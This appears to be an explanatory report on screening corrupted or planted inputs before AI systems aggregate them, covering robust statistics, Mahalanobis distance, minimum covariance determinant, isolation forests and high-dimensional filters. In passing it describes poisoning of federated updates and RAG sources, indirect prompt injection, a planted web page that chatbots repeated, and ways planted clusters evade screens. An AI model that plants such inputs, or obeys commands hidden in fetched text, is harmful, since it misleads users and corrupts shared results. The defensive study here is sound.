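# Screening corrupted or adversarial inputs before AI systems aggregate or summarise them

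## What is being screened, and the four ways inputs go wrong

Many AI systems combine material from many outside sources into a single output, such as a star rating, a trained model or a paragraph answering a question. This step is called aggregation. Some inputs will be wrong. For example, a customer may tap the wrong star, someone copying down a measurement may misplace a decimal point, or a hotel owner may review their own hotel under a false name. A screen scores inputs before aggregation and removes some or gives them less weight.

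Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1960s, under the name of robust statistics. Computer security researchers took it up later. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first attempts to mislead a learning system through its training data to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. The two fields use different words for similar things, so this report uses two terms throughout. A corrupted input is any input that does not come from the honest process the system is trying to measure, whether by accident or design. A planted input is a corrupted input that somebody made to change the result.

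### The pipeline

The systems look very different from outside but follow the same steps. Sources submit inputs, and the system represents each one as numbers so that the screen can compare them. The screen scores the inputs and drops or down-weights some of them. The aggregator then combines those that remain.

Review sites are the familiar case. Tripadvisor combines reviews into the score and ranking that a traveller sees beside a hotel's name. It reported receiving 31.1 million reviews in 2024 (Tripadvisor, 2025). Automated checks passed 87.8% of them, rejected 7.3% and sent the remaining 4.9% to human moderators. Staff looked at 4.2 million reviews in all, some after posting, and users could also report suspicious reviews.

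Inputs are harder to inspect in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model together. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server combines these updates, often by averaging them. Each update is an input, a list of perhaps millions of numbers. The server doesn't receive the underlying data, so there is little except the update itself to judge it by. Vassilev and colleagues class sending malicious updates as a form of model poisoning.

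Documents read by a language model are the newest case. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited an invented championship as evidence. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. This was a single stunt, so it doesn't show how often such pages succeed, but it does show how little effort a successful one can take.

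### Embeddings and retrieval

Star ratings and parameter updates are already numbers, but text has to be converted, usually into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a trained model produces to represent a passage, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. "The hotel was filthy" and "our room had not been cleaned" share hardly any words, but their embeddings should be close. A screen can use embeddings to check whether a text lies far from the others. Embeddings also let a system find text relevant to a question, which is the basis of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for that question. A typical RAG system splits its documents into passages and stores an embedding of each. When a question arrives, the system embeds it, fetches the passages with the nearest embeddings,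 and puts them in the model's prompt along with the question.

The model receives documents and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so a planted passage can carry either a false claim or a command. A command hidden in outside material is called an indirect prompt injection. The system also fetches only a handful of passages, so a planted page may be one in a billion on the web and still be one of the three that the model reads. On Germain's subject, a planted page had almost no honest pages to compete with because search interest was flat, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* observed.

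### Random error, two adversaries and the strategic source

Corrupted inputs differ in what lies behind them, and a screen that copes with one kind may be useless against another.

Random error is unintentional and does not adapt to the data or the screen. This makes it comparatively easy to handle, although errors can still share a cause, as when a faulty batch of sensors all read high.

An oblivious adversary does have an aim, which is to move the result, but must decide how to corrupt the data before seeing the sample. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give as an example the model of the statistician Peter Huber, in which the system draws its data from a mixture

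P = (1 − ε)X + εN.

Here X is the honest distribution, N is any distribution the adversary chooses, and ε is the contamination fraction, the share of all inputs that are corrupted. The adversary may know X exactly, but it doesn't know the particular draws. In Huber's version, it can add bad points but cannot remove good ones.

An adaptive adversary sees the honest sample before corrupting it. In what Diakonikolas and Kane call the strong contamination model, the adversary inspects all n samples and replaces up to εn of its choosing with arbitrary points. How much this extra knowledge helps the adversary has been an open question for some time. Blanc and Valiant (2026) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that a large enough sample cancels most of the advantage, though applying this result to real screens requires care.

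Knowledge of the data is also separate from knowledge of the system. An attacker may know how a site's fraud filter works without having seen any honest reviews, or the reverse. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its defences, and black-box when the attacker has almost none. From here on, "adaptive adversary" means one who sees the honest sample and often the screen as well.

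A strategic source has a stake in the result and reports whatever serves that stake. It doesn't necessarily want to do damage, and it may be a legitimate participant whose input the system needs. Of the fraud that Tripadvisor caught in 2024, 54% was "review boosting", in which owners, employees or others tied to a business praised it. Motives vary; in *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology*, Su, Das and Thomas (2026) treat self-reported vaccination and mask-wearing as strategic data, and note that people misreport to escape penalties, to gain access to benefits, or to express distrust of the health authorities.

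Strategic sources also differ in how far ahead they think. Anand and Akyol (2024), in *On the Impact of Bounded Rationality in Strategic Data Gathering*, model a survey with three types of respondent. The first answers honestly. The second skews its answer, assuming that everyone else is honest and that the analyst will take all answers at face value. The third also skews its answer, but assumes that the other respondents are a mixture of the first two types and that the analyst expects the same mixture. A correction designed for the second type will be inaccurate for the third.

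A screen often shouldn't remove such sources outright, because a biased report can still carry information. Suppose a source knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants the aggregator's estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. Nobody can check the report. An exact figure is then worth little, because the source has reason to inflate it and the aggregator knows this. But if the source can say only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above, it has no reason to lie. The aggregator's best estimates are the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. A source whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two reports. Sources with smaller numbers prefer "low" and those with larger numbers prefer "high". For a general bias b, the dividing line is ½ − 2b. Once b reaches ¼, no such line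 exists and the report carries no information.

*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit for a user who hands a dataset to a learning system. The paper is mainly concerned with a biased system facing an honest user, the reverse of the case here, but the result depends only on the gap between the two sides' objectives. The paper also distinguishes this setting from data poisoning, where researchers usually assume that the system trains directly on the corrupted samples. In the paper's model, the system accounts for the possibility that the dataset is slanted when drawing inferences from it.

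The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. A company that publishes a list of the ten best products with its own in first place is a strategic source. If it studies which pages a chatbot cites and rewrites the list to match them, it comes close to being an adaptive adversary. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a study in which ChatGPT cited a self-ranking company blog post in about 44% of searches for the "best" something. Germain said the reward is a lot of traffic.

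### How much corruption an average can take

Ten honest reports of the wait at a clinic might be 17, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23 minutes. The mean and median are both 20 (for an even number of values, the median is the average of the middle two). Somebody then replaces some of the reports, starting with the lowest.

| Replacement | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| One report becomes 1,000 | 118.3 | 20.5 |
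| Four reports become 1,000 | 412.7 | 22.5 |
| Five reports become 1,000 | 510.7 | 511.5 |
| Six reports become 1,000 | 608.7 | 1,000 |
| Four reports become 23 | 21.9 | 22.5 |

A single bad value can move the mean by any amount. Changing the 1,000 to a million pushes the mean above 100,000 but leaves the median at 20.5. With four bad values, the median is still within the range of the good ones. With five, one of the two middle values is false, and that value can move the median by any amount. With six, both middle values are false, and if all six bad values are the same number, that number is the median.

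The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives it as 1/n for the mean of n values, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and about 50% for the median. No sensible estimator of the centre does better than 50%, because beyond that the corrupted values are the majority and the data can't show which group is uncorrupted. However, on clean, normally distributed data, the median needs roughly 1.6 times as many observations as the mean to be equally precise.

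Breakdown is a fairly crude measure, because an estimate can be badly wrong without being arbitrarily wrong. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that under contamination, part of the error depends on ε and remains however much data one collects. On a bounded scale, the mean cannot be arbitrarily wrong, but it can still shift enough to matter. If a fraction ε of star ratings are planted, on a scale from one to five, they can shift the average by at most 4ε. At 9% contamination that is 0.36 of a star, which would be enough to reorder a list of similar hotels.

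Nobody observes the contamination fraction, ε, directly. The review platform Trustpilot (2026) removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of submissions, against 7% the year before. The company attributes the rise in removals to growth and better detection. But these figures count only what the screen caught, so a rising share could mean more fakes, a better screen or a lower threshold for removal. The contamination fraction that matters to a reader is the share of fakes among the reviews that remain.

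### Two errors, and why an outlier is not the same as a corrupted input

A screen can let a corrupted input through, or it can remove an honest one, which is a false positive. Lowering the threshold for suspicion generally lets fewer corrupted inputs through but removes more honest ones.

Screening can miss even crude errors. Rousseeuw and Hubert take five measurements of a length, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, and suppose that the fourth is recorded as 63.1. A common rule subtracts the mean from each value, divides by the standard deviation, and flags any result above 2.5. The wrong value scores only 1.79 because it raises the mean and inflates the standard deviation, an effect statisticians call masking. With five values, no score can exceed 1.79, so the rule could not have flagged any value. Using the median instead of the mean, and a measure based on the median distance from the median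 instead of the standard deviation, gives the same value a score of 1,277.5.

Planted inputs get through for other reasons, sometimes without any disguise. The British consumer organisation Which? found that two reviewers had posted the same five-star review in French within two days, stating in it that the company and its reviews were fake.

False positives are harder to document. In February 2026, business owners complained in Google's forums that genuine reviews were disappearing. One reported losing 100 of 260 recent reviews, in a thread collected by Search Engine Roundtable's *Complaints Over Google Reviews Being Removed Again* (2026). Some of these complaints are probably right, but owners have an incentive to say the removed reviews were genuine, and outsiders cannot check which ones were.

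Both errors come from confusing outliers with corrupted inputs, which is easy to do. An outlier is an input far from the pattern of the rest, but its position doesn't determine whether it is corrupted, which depends on its origin. Rousseeuw and Hubert discuss a cluster of 47 stars in which four giants lie so far from the others that they tilt a fitted line of brightness against temperature the wrong way. The giants were measured correctly but belong to a different population. Similarly, a report from a patient who really did wait three hours at the clinic would look just as odd among the ten, and would be the one most worth reading.

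The last row of the table shows the converse, that corrupted inputs need not be outliers. Four planted reports of 23 minutes move the median exactly as far as four reports of 1,000, and each matches a value that an honest patient gave, so no test of individual values would pick them out. This attack requires an adaptive adversary, because replacing the four lowest reports means knowing which they are. When each input has several measurements, corruption can be hidden in more ways, but there is also more to check. Tools such as Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the measurements vary together, are useful for this. Some of the literature, including Diakonikolas and Kane, uses "outlier" for any corrupted point, wherever it lies, but here "outlier" and "corrupted" have different meanings.

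### Three views of what to do

One view is that the system should detect bad inputs and remove them before they reach the aggregator. Another is that detection will always miss some, so the system should limit how much any single input can change the result, as taking the median does. A third is that the system should judge the source more than the input, considering who sent it, what they stand to gain, and whether the system can make honesty in the sender's interest.

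Most working systems mix these, and people who favour different mixtures tend to guess differently about three questions. The first is whether harmful inputs look unusual even when their author knows how the screen works. The second is whether harmful inputs are few and independent, or whether one actor might pose as many sources (a Sybil attack) and so command a majority. The third is how many honest contributors, particularly unusual ones, the screen excludes.

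## Detecting outliers in several dimensions at once

The classical way to remove bad inputs is to find where most of the data lie, measure how far each input is from there, and drop the ones beyond a cut-off. But most inputs to AI systems consist of several numbers, and an input can be ordinary in each number yet very unusual as a whole.

Suppose a hotel site asks guests to score cleanliness and their overall stay. The two scores usually rise and fall together, so a review that rates cleanliness very high and the stay very low is odd. But each of those scores is common on its own, so a screen that checks them separately will miss the review.

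### Mahalanobis distance

The usual tool for this is Mahalanobis distance, which the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. It measures how far an input lies from the centre of the data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. The squared distance of an input x is

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ in effect divides by the variance in each direction, so a step of a given length adds more to d in directions where the data vary little. With one feature, d is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

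For two standardised features (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation r, the formula becomes

d² = (x₁² − 2r·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²).

If the correlation is 0.9, the point (2, 2) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or about 4.2, while the point (2, −2) has one of (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19, or 80. Both points are at a straight-line distance of 2.83 from the centre. But the data have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal where the two features rise together and only 0.1 across it, so the same straight-line distance is much more unusual across the diagonal than along it.

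If the honest data follow a normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. The usual cut-off is the 97.5th percentile, which is 7.38 for two features. With this cut-off, (2, 2) passes and (2, −2) fails by a wide margin, although neither 2 nor −2 is unusual for either feature alone.

This cut-off will reject 2.5% of honest inputs, even when nobody has planted fake ones. A rule with that error rate would reject more than 700,000 honest reviews if applied to the 31 million that Tripadvisor received in 2024.

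### Masking and swamping

The formula needs the mean and covariance of the honest data, which the screen doesn't have. Estimating them from all the data, corrupted inputs included, can cause masking, as with the misplaced decimal point among the five lengths. With several features, corrupted inputs can change the shape and tilt of the ellipse that represents normal behaviour, as well as the spread.

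If the two features have correlation 0.9 among the genuine inputs, but a fifth of all inputs are planted at (2, −2), the mean moves to (0.4, −0.4). The variance across the diagonal rises from 0.1 to 1.36, while the variance along it falls from 1.9 to 1.52 because the planted inputs are all at the midpoint in that direction.

| Input | Squared distance, honest mean and covariance | Squared distance, all data |
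|---|---|---|
| Planted, (2, −2) | 80 | 3.8 |
| Honest, (2, 2) | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Honest, (2.4, 2.4) | 6.1 | 7.8 |

With a cut-off of 7.38, the screen now keeps every planted input and removes the honest one at (2.4, 2.4). *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (Avanzi, Lavender and colleagues, 2022), a paper on insurance claims, calls the second error swamping, which happens when outliers distort the estimates so much that regular observations look like outliers. Masking and swamping also occur when an analyst fits a regression and looks for large errors. In an example from *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026), contaminated cases pull an ordinary least-squares fit towards themselves, which shrinks their own errors and enlarges those of regular cases. A robust fit to the same data flags all the outliers and almost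 none of the clean cases.

A little algebra shows how bad masking can get. Suppose a share ε of a large dataset sits at a single point whose true squared distance is D². Its squared distance computed from all the data is then

(1 − ε)D² / (1 + εD²),

which stays below (1 − ε)/ε however far away the point is. For two features, this means that a cluster making up 12% of the data can never exceed the cut-off of 7.38. With 13 features the cut-off rises to 24.7, and a cluster of 4% is safe. One might expect extra features to make planted inputs easier to catch, but against a tight cluster they don't help this particular screen, and the higher cut-off makes things worse.

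### The minimum covariance determinant

The remedy is to compute the mean and covariance from a part of the data that is probably clean. The best-known method is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), introduced by Peter Rousseeuw in 1984, which looks for the most tightly packed majority of the data. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) describes the standard algorithm, FastMCD, which runs roughly as follows for n inputs with p features.

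1. Choose h, the number of inputs to use, somewhere between half of n and all of it.
2. Draw p + 1 inputs at random and compute their mean and covariance. Measure the distance of all n inputs from these, and keep the h nearest.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of those h inputs, measure all n distances again, and keep the h nearest. This is called a concentration step. Repeat it until the subset stops changing.
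4. Do this from many random starts, and keep the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant.
5. Rescale that covariance, since the tightest part of a dataset understates the spread of the whole. Then drop every input beyond the chi-square cut-off, and recompute the mean and covariance from all the rest.

The determinant grows with the volume of the ellipse around the data. In the example above, the honest data have a determinant of 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Adding the planted inputs, which make up a fifth of the total, raises it to 1.52 × 1.36, or about 2.07. A subset that leaves out the planted inputs is therefore far tighter than one in which they make up a fifth.

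Checking every subset is impractical, as there are about 59 quadrillion ways to choose 30 inputs from 59. The algorithm instead repeats the concentration step, which never raises the determinant. Since there are only finitely many subsets, the process must stop. It may stop at a subset that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so the algorithm needs many starts. To save time, FastMCD takes two steps from each start and continues only with the ten most promising.

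The starts are small because a small random draw is more likely to be clean. If a fifth of the inputs are corrupted, three random inputs are all clean about half the time, but thirty are all clean only about once in 800 draws. A start needs one more input than there are features, so clean draws become rarer as features are added. At the same corruption rate, 4% of draws are clean with 13 features, and about one in six billion with 100. A later version, DetMCD, starts from six fixed estimates that are already fairly resistant to outliers, instead of from random draws.

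Step 5, the final reweighting, recovers some of the precision lost by using only half the data. On clean, normally distributed data with two features, the raw MCD estimate of a variance is 6% as efficient as the ordinary one when h is half the data, so it needs about 17 times as many inputs for the same precision. According to Hubert and colleagues, reweighting raises this efficiency to 45.5%. With ten features, it raises efficiency from 20.5% to 82%.

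### What the breakdown point promises

The breakdown point of the exact MCD is the smaller of n − h + 1 and h − p, divided by n, as long as no more than p honest inputs lie on the same hyperplane. With n − h + 1 corrupted inputs, every subset of size h must contain at least one, which the adversary can place anywhere. With h − p corrupted inputs, the adversary can place them all on a hyperplane through p honest ones. These h inputs have zero volume, so the method selects them and produces a useless covariance estimate.

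For a large dataset with few features, setting h near half of n gives a breakdown point close to the maximum of 50%. Setting h to three quarters of n gives about 25%. In small datasets, the number of features also matters. With 59 inputs and 13 features, for example, the highest possible breakdown point is 23/59, or 39%.

These figures call for caution because they apply to the exact solution, while people use fast approximate algorithms in practice. In *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD*, Schreurs, Vranckx and colleagues (2020) point out that nobody can formally prove a breakdown value for these algorithms, although simulations suggest they are highly robust.

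The other reason is that an estimate can be quite wrong without breaking down. In the clinic example, somebody changed the four lowest of the ten waiting times to 23 minutes. The tightest six values are now the five 23s and the 22, and their mean is 22.8, whereas the mean of the original ten times was 20. The raw MCD does worse here than the median (22.5) and even the plain average (21.9), because it uses the most tightly clustered values and repeated values have no spread.

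### An example with wine

Hubert and colleagues apply the method to chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines of one type, beginning with two constituents, malic acid and proline. The ordinary ellipse is so wide that it covers nearly all the wines. Only three wines stand out as mild outliers by the ordinary distances, compared with eight outliers by the robust distances. The outliers also create a negative correlation between the two constituents that most of the wines don't show. The ordinary correlation is −0.37, and the robust one is 0.10.

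In two dimensions, a person could have spotted the stray wines on a plot. All 13 constituents can't be plotted together, and with all of them the contrast between robust and ordinary distances is sharper. Seven wines stand out clearly by robust distance, along with a few milder cases, but the ordinary distances flag none of the seven. This total masking is not surprising, because seven wines are 12% of the sample, three times the share at which a perfectly tight cluster could go undetected among 13 features.

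The example shows that the method finds outliers, but it doesn't establish whether the seven wines were corrupted inputs, since a laboratory error and an unusual vineyard could produce the same distance. Hubert and colleagues warn that the chi-square cut-off often flags too many inputs, because it is accurate only for large samples. For smaller samples, they recommend a cut-off from the F-distribution.

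### Too many features, too few inputs

The MCD needs more inputs in its subset than there are features, or else every subset is flat and its covariance matrix has a determinant of zero. The usual advice is to have more than five inputs per feature for reasonable accuracy. The wine data, with 59 wines and 13 constituents, fall slightly short.

Sets of text embeddings fall much further short of the rule. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, the rule requires more than 5,000 texts. Few hotels have that many reviews, and a RAG system that has fetched three passages has far too few texts.

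Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2018), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, get around this by blending the covariance of the subset with a fixed matrix, the target:

K = ρT + (1 − ρ)S.

The method uses a blended covariance matrix, K = ρT + (1 − ρ)S, where S is the rescaled covariance of the subset, T is the target, and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. The simplest target treats the standardised features as uncorrelated. The ellipse defined by K always has some volume, so the method can compute distances however many features there are, and the concentration steps still work. The analyst chooses ρ from the data, taking the smallest value that keeps the variance in the ellipse's widest direction at no more than 50 times that in its narrowest.

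Blending can make outliers harder to detect, as the two-feature example shows. There the ratio of variances is 1.9 to 0.1, or 19, so the rule would set ρ to zero and change nothing. If the data were scarcer and ρ had to be 0.5, the squared distance of (2, −2) would fall from 80 to 14.5. At ρ = 1, both (2, 2) and (2, −2) would score 8, and the screen would lose the information that made it better than checking one feature at a time. With 200 reviews and 1,000-number embeddings, the data have no variation in at least 800 directions, so distances there depend on the target the analyst picked.

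Hubert and colleagues report that the regularised method does well in simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions. Computer scientists have since taken a different approach to high-dimensional data, using filters that look for directions in which the data vary more than uncorrupted data should.

### When honest inputs form several groups

The MCD assumes that honest inputs form a single, roughly elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle, but plenty of honest data don't. Suppose 70% of a hotel's reviews come from business travellers and 30% from families, and their scores form two separate clouds. If h is half the data, the tightest subset will probably contain only business travellers, and the families will look like outliers. The method can't distinguish a minority with different needs from a batch of fake accounts.

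Methods that fit an ellipse can also wrongly flag genuine values in skewed data, because an ellipse is symmetrical. Avanzi and colleagues study insurance claims, which have a long tail of large but genuine values. They use a measure called adjusted outlyingness, which scales deviations above and below the median differently. This measure is less robust to outliers, with a breakdown point of 25%.

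Schreurs and colleagues handle irregularly shaped data by replacing the features with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two inputs. They then compute the regularised MCD from the table of pairwise similarities alone. With a suitable kernel, this is equivalent to transforming the space so that the honest data look like a single cloud, and the boundary around them in the original space can be curved. The method can also work on raw text, using a kernel that compares two emails by the strings of letters they share. The analyst still has to choose the kernel, and if the boundary is flexible enough to fit any pattern in the honest data, it may also fit a pattern planted by an attacker.

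### Choosing h

All of these methods need a value for h before anyone knows how much corruption there is. Boudt and colleagues say that the number of inputs left out should be at least the number of outliers. The conventional choices for h are half the data for safety or three quarters for efficiency. Reweighting reduces the effects of a poor choice but doesn't remove them, because the initial subset determines the distances used to decide which inputs come back.

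Heng, Shen and Lange (2024), in *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem*, choose h by looking for stable answers. They draw pairs of random resamples from the data, run the MCD on both, and count how often the two runs disagree about which inputs are outliers. They repeat this for many values of h and favour those with the least disagreement. However, more than one value may be stable. If a few outliers are enormous and others moderate, removing only the enormous ones also gives a consistent answer. Heng and colleagues therefore also check how much the estimated mean and covariance vary between resamples.

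*Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (Li and Jin, November 2026) proposes a newer method that needs no resampling. It increases the subset size h one input at a time and records the distance of the nearest input still outside the subset. This distance tends to rise slowly while the subset is taking in honest inputs, and is large when only a separate group of outliers remains outside. Once the subset starts to take in that group, the ellipse stretches towards it and the remaining distances shrink. The method therefore chooses the h at the first peak in the distance. To ignore small bumps, it compares each value with its neighbours in a window covering 8% of the data on either side.

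In simulations with corrupted inputs placed far from the honest ones, the rule used close to the right share of the data without being given the contamination fraction. On average, it used between 87% and 90% of the data with 10% contamination, depending on the setting, and almost exactly 70% with 30% contamination.

The same simulations show how much error a wrong guess can cause. If 30% of the inputs are corrupted and h is three quarters of the data, the subset has to include some of them. In a test with 2,000 inputs, 200 features and the corrupted inputs packed closely together, the estimated centre was off by 113 units, against 0.26 for the adaptive rule. The robust method with the wrong setting did worse than a plain average of all the data, which would have been off by only about 64 units because the cluster was about 212 units away. When the corrupted inputs lay in random directions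 instead, three quarters still performed competitively, since scattered outliers don't pull the ellipse in any one direction.

On real data the differences are smaller. Li and Jin analysed 1,573 pixels of a satellite radar image, eight of them documented as clear outliers. The adaptive rule and both conventional choices excluded all eight, but the adaptive rule kept 1,522 pixels while the others kept 1,465. Nobody knows whether the 57 extra pixels are outliers, but a screen that catches the known cases while removing less is generally preferable.

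The rule depends on a gap between the honest inputs and the corrupted ones. In one set of simulations, 450 of 500 inputs were clean, and the corrupted ones lay in random directions at varying distances. For some distances the average chosen h was as high as 488, which is large enough to include at least 38 corrupted inputs. The supporting theory also assumes that the honest inputs follow an elliptical distribution and that there is only a small amount of contamination, all at a single point.

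### Isolation forests and nearest neighbours

Some detectors make no assumption about the shape of the honest data. The isolation forest, introduced in 2008, relies on the idea that an unusual input is easy to separate from the others. It picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value of that feature, and keeps splitting each part until every input is alone. An input far from the rest usually ends up alone after a few splits. The algorithm builds many such trees, typically 100 with 256 inputs each, and averages the number of splits, E[h] (this h is a depth, unrelated to the subset size in the MCD). The score, as given by Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, is

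s = 2^(−E[h]/c),

where c is a typical depth for a tree of that size, about 10.2 for 256 inputs. An input with average depth scores 0.5, and one that is alone after four splits scores 0.76.

In *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the splits as a random walk and derive an exact formula for the expected depth when there is a single feature. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the formula gives an average of 1.4 splits to isolate the 10 and 3.4 to isolate the 3.

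Nearest-neighbour methods score each input by its distance to the k closest inputs, so isolated inputs get high scores. A variant called the local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours. This helps when legitimate data include both dense and sparse groups.

Szalai and Horváth compare the methods on artificial data using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal point. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On data with one sparse and one dense cloud and anomalies in a ring around the dense one, LOF scored 1.000, the isolation forest 0.961 and nearest neighbours 0.846. When the anomalies formed one tight cluster, the isolation forest scored 0.956, but LOF fell to 0.365 and nearest neighbours to 0.002. Nearest neighbours rated nearly every anomaly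 as more normal than nearly every normal point, because each anomaly had others close to it.

That result matters for planted inputs because one person posting many similar reviews produces this kind of cluster. Raising k above the size of the cluster solves the problem in principle, but choosing k then requires knowing roughly how many copies to expect. Isolation forests have no such setting. However, Zheng and colleagues prove that, with one feature, the gap needed to expose every member of a cluster at the edge of the data grows with the square of the cluster's size. Doubling the number of copies therefore quadruples the required gap. Isolation forests are also relatively insensitive to an anomaly between two honest groups.

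No method is best on every dataset. On the smaller datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for testing these detectors, Szalai and Horváth found average AUCs of 0.756 for the isolation forest, 0.748 for nearest neighbours and 0.648 for LOF. Scores varied widely between datasets. On one called letter, nearest neighbours scored 0.901 and the isolation forest 0.636, but on musk the isolation forest had a perfect score and nearest neighbours scored 0.756. The dataset closest to this report's subject is SpamBase, whose anomalies are spam emails. The isolation forest scored 0.629 on it, nearest neighbours 0.545 and LOF 0.433, and the best of all the methods tested reached only 0.688.

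## Filtering high-dimensional data with guarantees

When inputs have only two features, most honest ones lie near the centre, so a distant one stands out. Distance becomes less informative as the number of features grows, and with thousands of features, hardly any honest input lies near the centre. A planted input can then sit at an ordinary distance and still do a lot of damage. In 2016, computer scientists introduced filters that overcome this problem and provably limit how far planted inputs can move the mean, even if some get through.

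### Why distance stops helping

Suppose each honest input has d independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's squared distance from the centre is a sum of d squares that average 1, so its distance is close to √d. For d = 10,000, √d is 100, and about 95% of honest inputs are between 98.6 and 101.4 units from the centre.

Suppose an attacker plants 5% of the inputs at a distance of 100 from the true mean, all in the same direction. Even a screen that uses the true mean and covariance will let them through, because the usual cut-off is about 101.4. But they move the mean by 0.05 × 100 = 5, whereas the mean of a million honest inputs would typically be off by only 0.1. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the shift is generally ε√d, where ε is the fraction of planted inputs and d is the number of features, so it grows with the number of features.

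Checking one feature at a time does no better. A planted input with the value 1 in all 10,000 features would be at a distance of 100, but each feature would be within one standard deviation of its mean. With such inputs, taking the median of each feature separately would give an error of 6.6, larger than the mean's.

An honest input is at a distance of 100 because it is about 1 away in each of 10,000 directions, whereas the planted inputs are 100 away in a single direction. Plotting the data along that direction would make the planted inputs obvious, because nearly all honest inputs would fall between −3 and 3, but the main difficulty is finding that direction.

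The variance gives it away. Without planted inputs, the variance is 1 in every direction. With them, the variance along the line is

(1 − ε) × 1 + ε(1 − ε) × 100² = 0.95 + 475 ≈ 476.

The planted inputs in this example are identical, so a check for duplicates would also find them. An adversary could evade that check by adding separate random noise to each one and using a smaller common shift. If half the squared distance is noise, the mean still moves by 3.5 and the variance along the line is still about 240.

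If the planted inputs instead lie in random directions, they mostly cancel out. Among a million inputs, 50,000 planted ones at a distance of 100 would then move the mean by only about 0.02. It may be impossible to tell these from honest inputs, but when the goal is to estimate the mean, a screen only has to find planted inputs that shift the mean in a similar direction.

### The strong contamination model

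Guarantees in this field usually hold in the strong contamination model, where an adaptive adversary with unlimited computing power sees all n samples and replaces up to εn of them. The honest samples come from an unknown distribution in a known family, such as the normal distributions. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024) uses a version in which the adversary also knows the distribution, its true mean and the algorithm, so a guarantee holds even if the adversary knows how the screen works. The guarantee depends on ε, which must be below one half, as it must for the median.

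The adversary's power to remove honest inputs matters because screening can't restore them. Removing the 5% of honest inputs that lie farthest in one direction moves the mean of the rest by 0.11, and the mean would still be off by that much even if a screen then caught every planted input.

Some error is unavoidable even if the adversary can only add points. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0.13 apart overlap so much that an adversary who controls 5% of the data can make their samples indistinguishable. Any estimator must then be wrong by at least 0.065 in one of the two cases, however much data it has. The unavoidable error is proportional to ε, the adversary's share of the data, and does not depend on the number of features.

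The Tukey median, which generalises the median to many dimensions, has long been known to come this close, but nobody knows how to compute it quickly. A related method that Diakonikolas and Kane describe takes time that grows like 2^d, which has more than 3,000 digits when d = 10,000. The methods that ran fast enough had errors that grew with d. In 1997 Peter Huber complained that the recent proposals seemed unable to handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

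### How the filter works

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension. The same year, Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala independently published a method whose error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the dimension. The more practical of the first paper's two algorithms is a filter, which works as follows when honest data have variance 1 in every direction.

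1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current inputs.
2. Find the direction in which they vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it is the largest eigenvalue.
3. If that variance is close to 1, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, reduce each input to a single number, its position along that direction. Find a distance from the mean beyond which there are many more inputs than honest data would produce, and remove everything beyond it.
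5. Return to step 1.

In the example, the filter first finds a direction with a variance of 476. Along that direction, 5% of the inputs lie 95 units from the mean, where a normal distribution would have almost none, so the filter removes them. In the second round, it finds a variance near 1 and stops. A cleverer adversary might split the planted inputs among several perpendicular directions, so the filter recomputes the direction each round.

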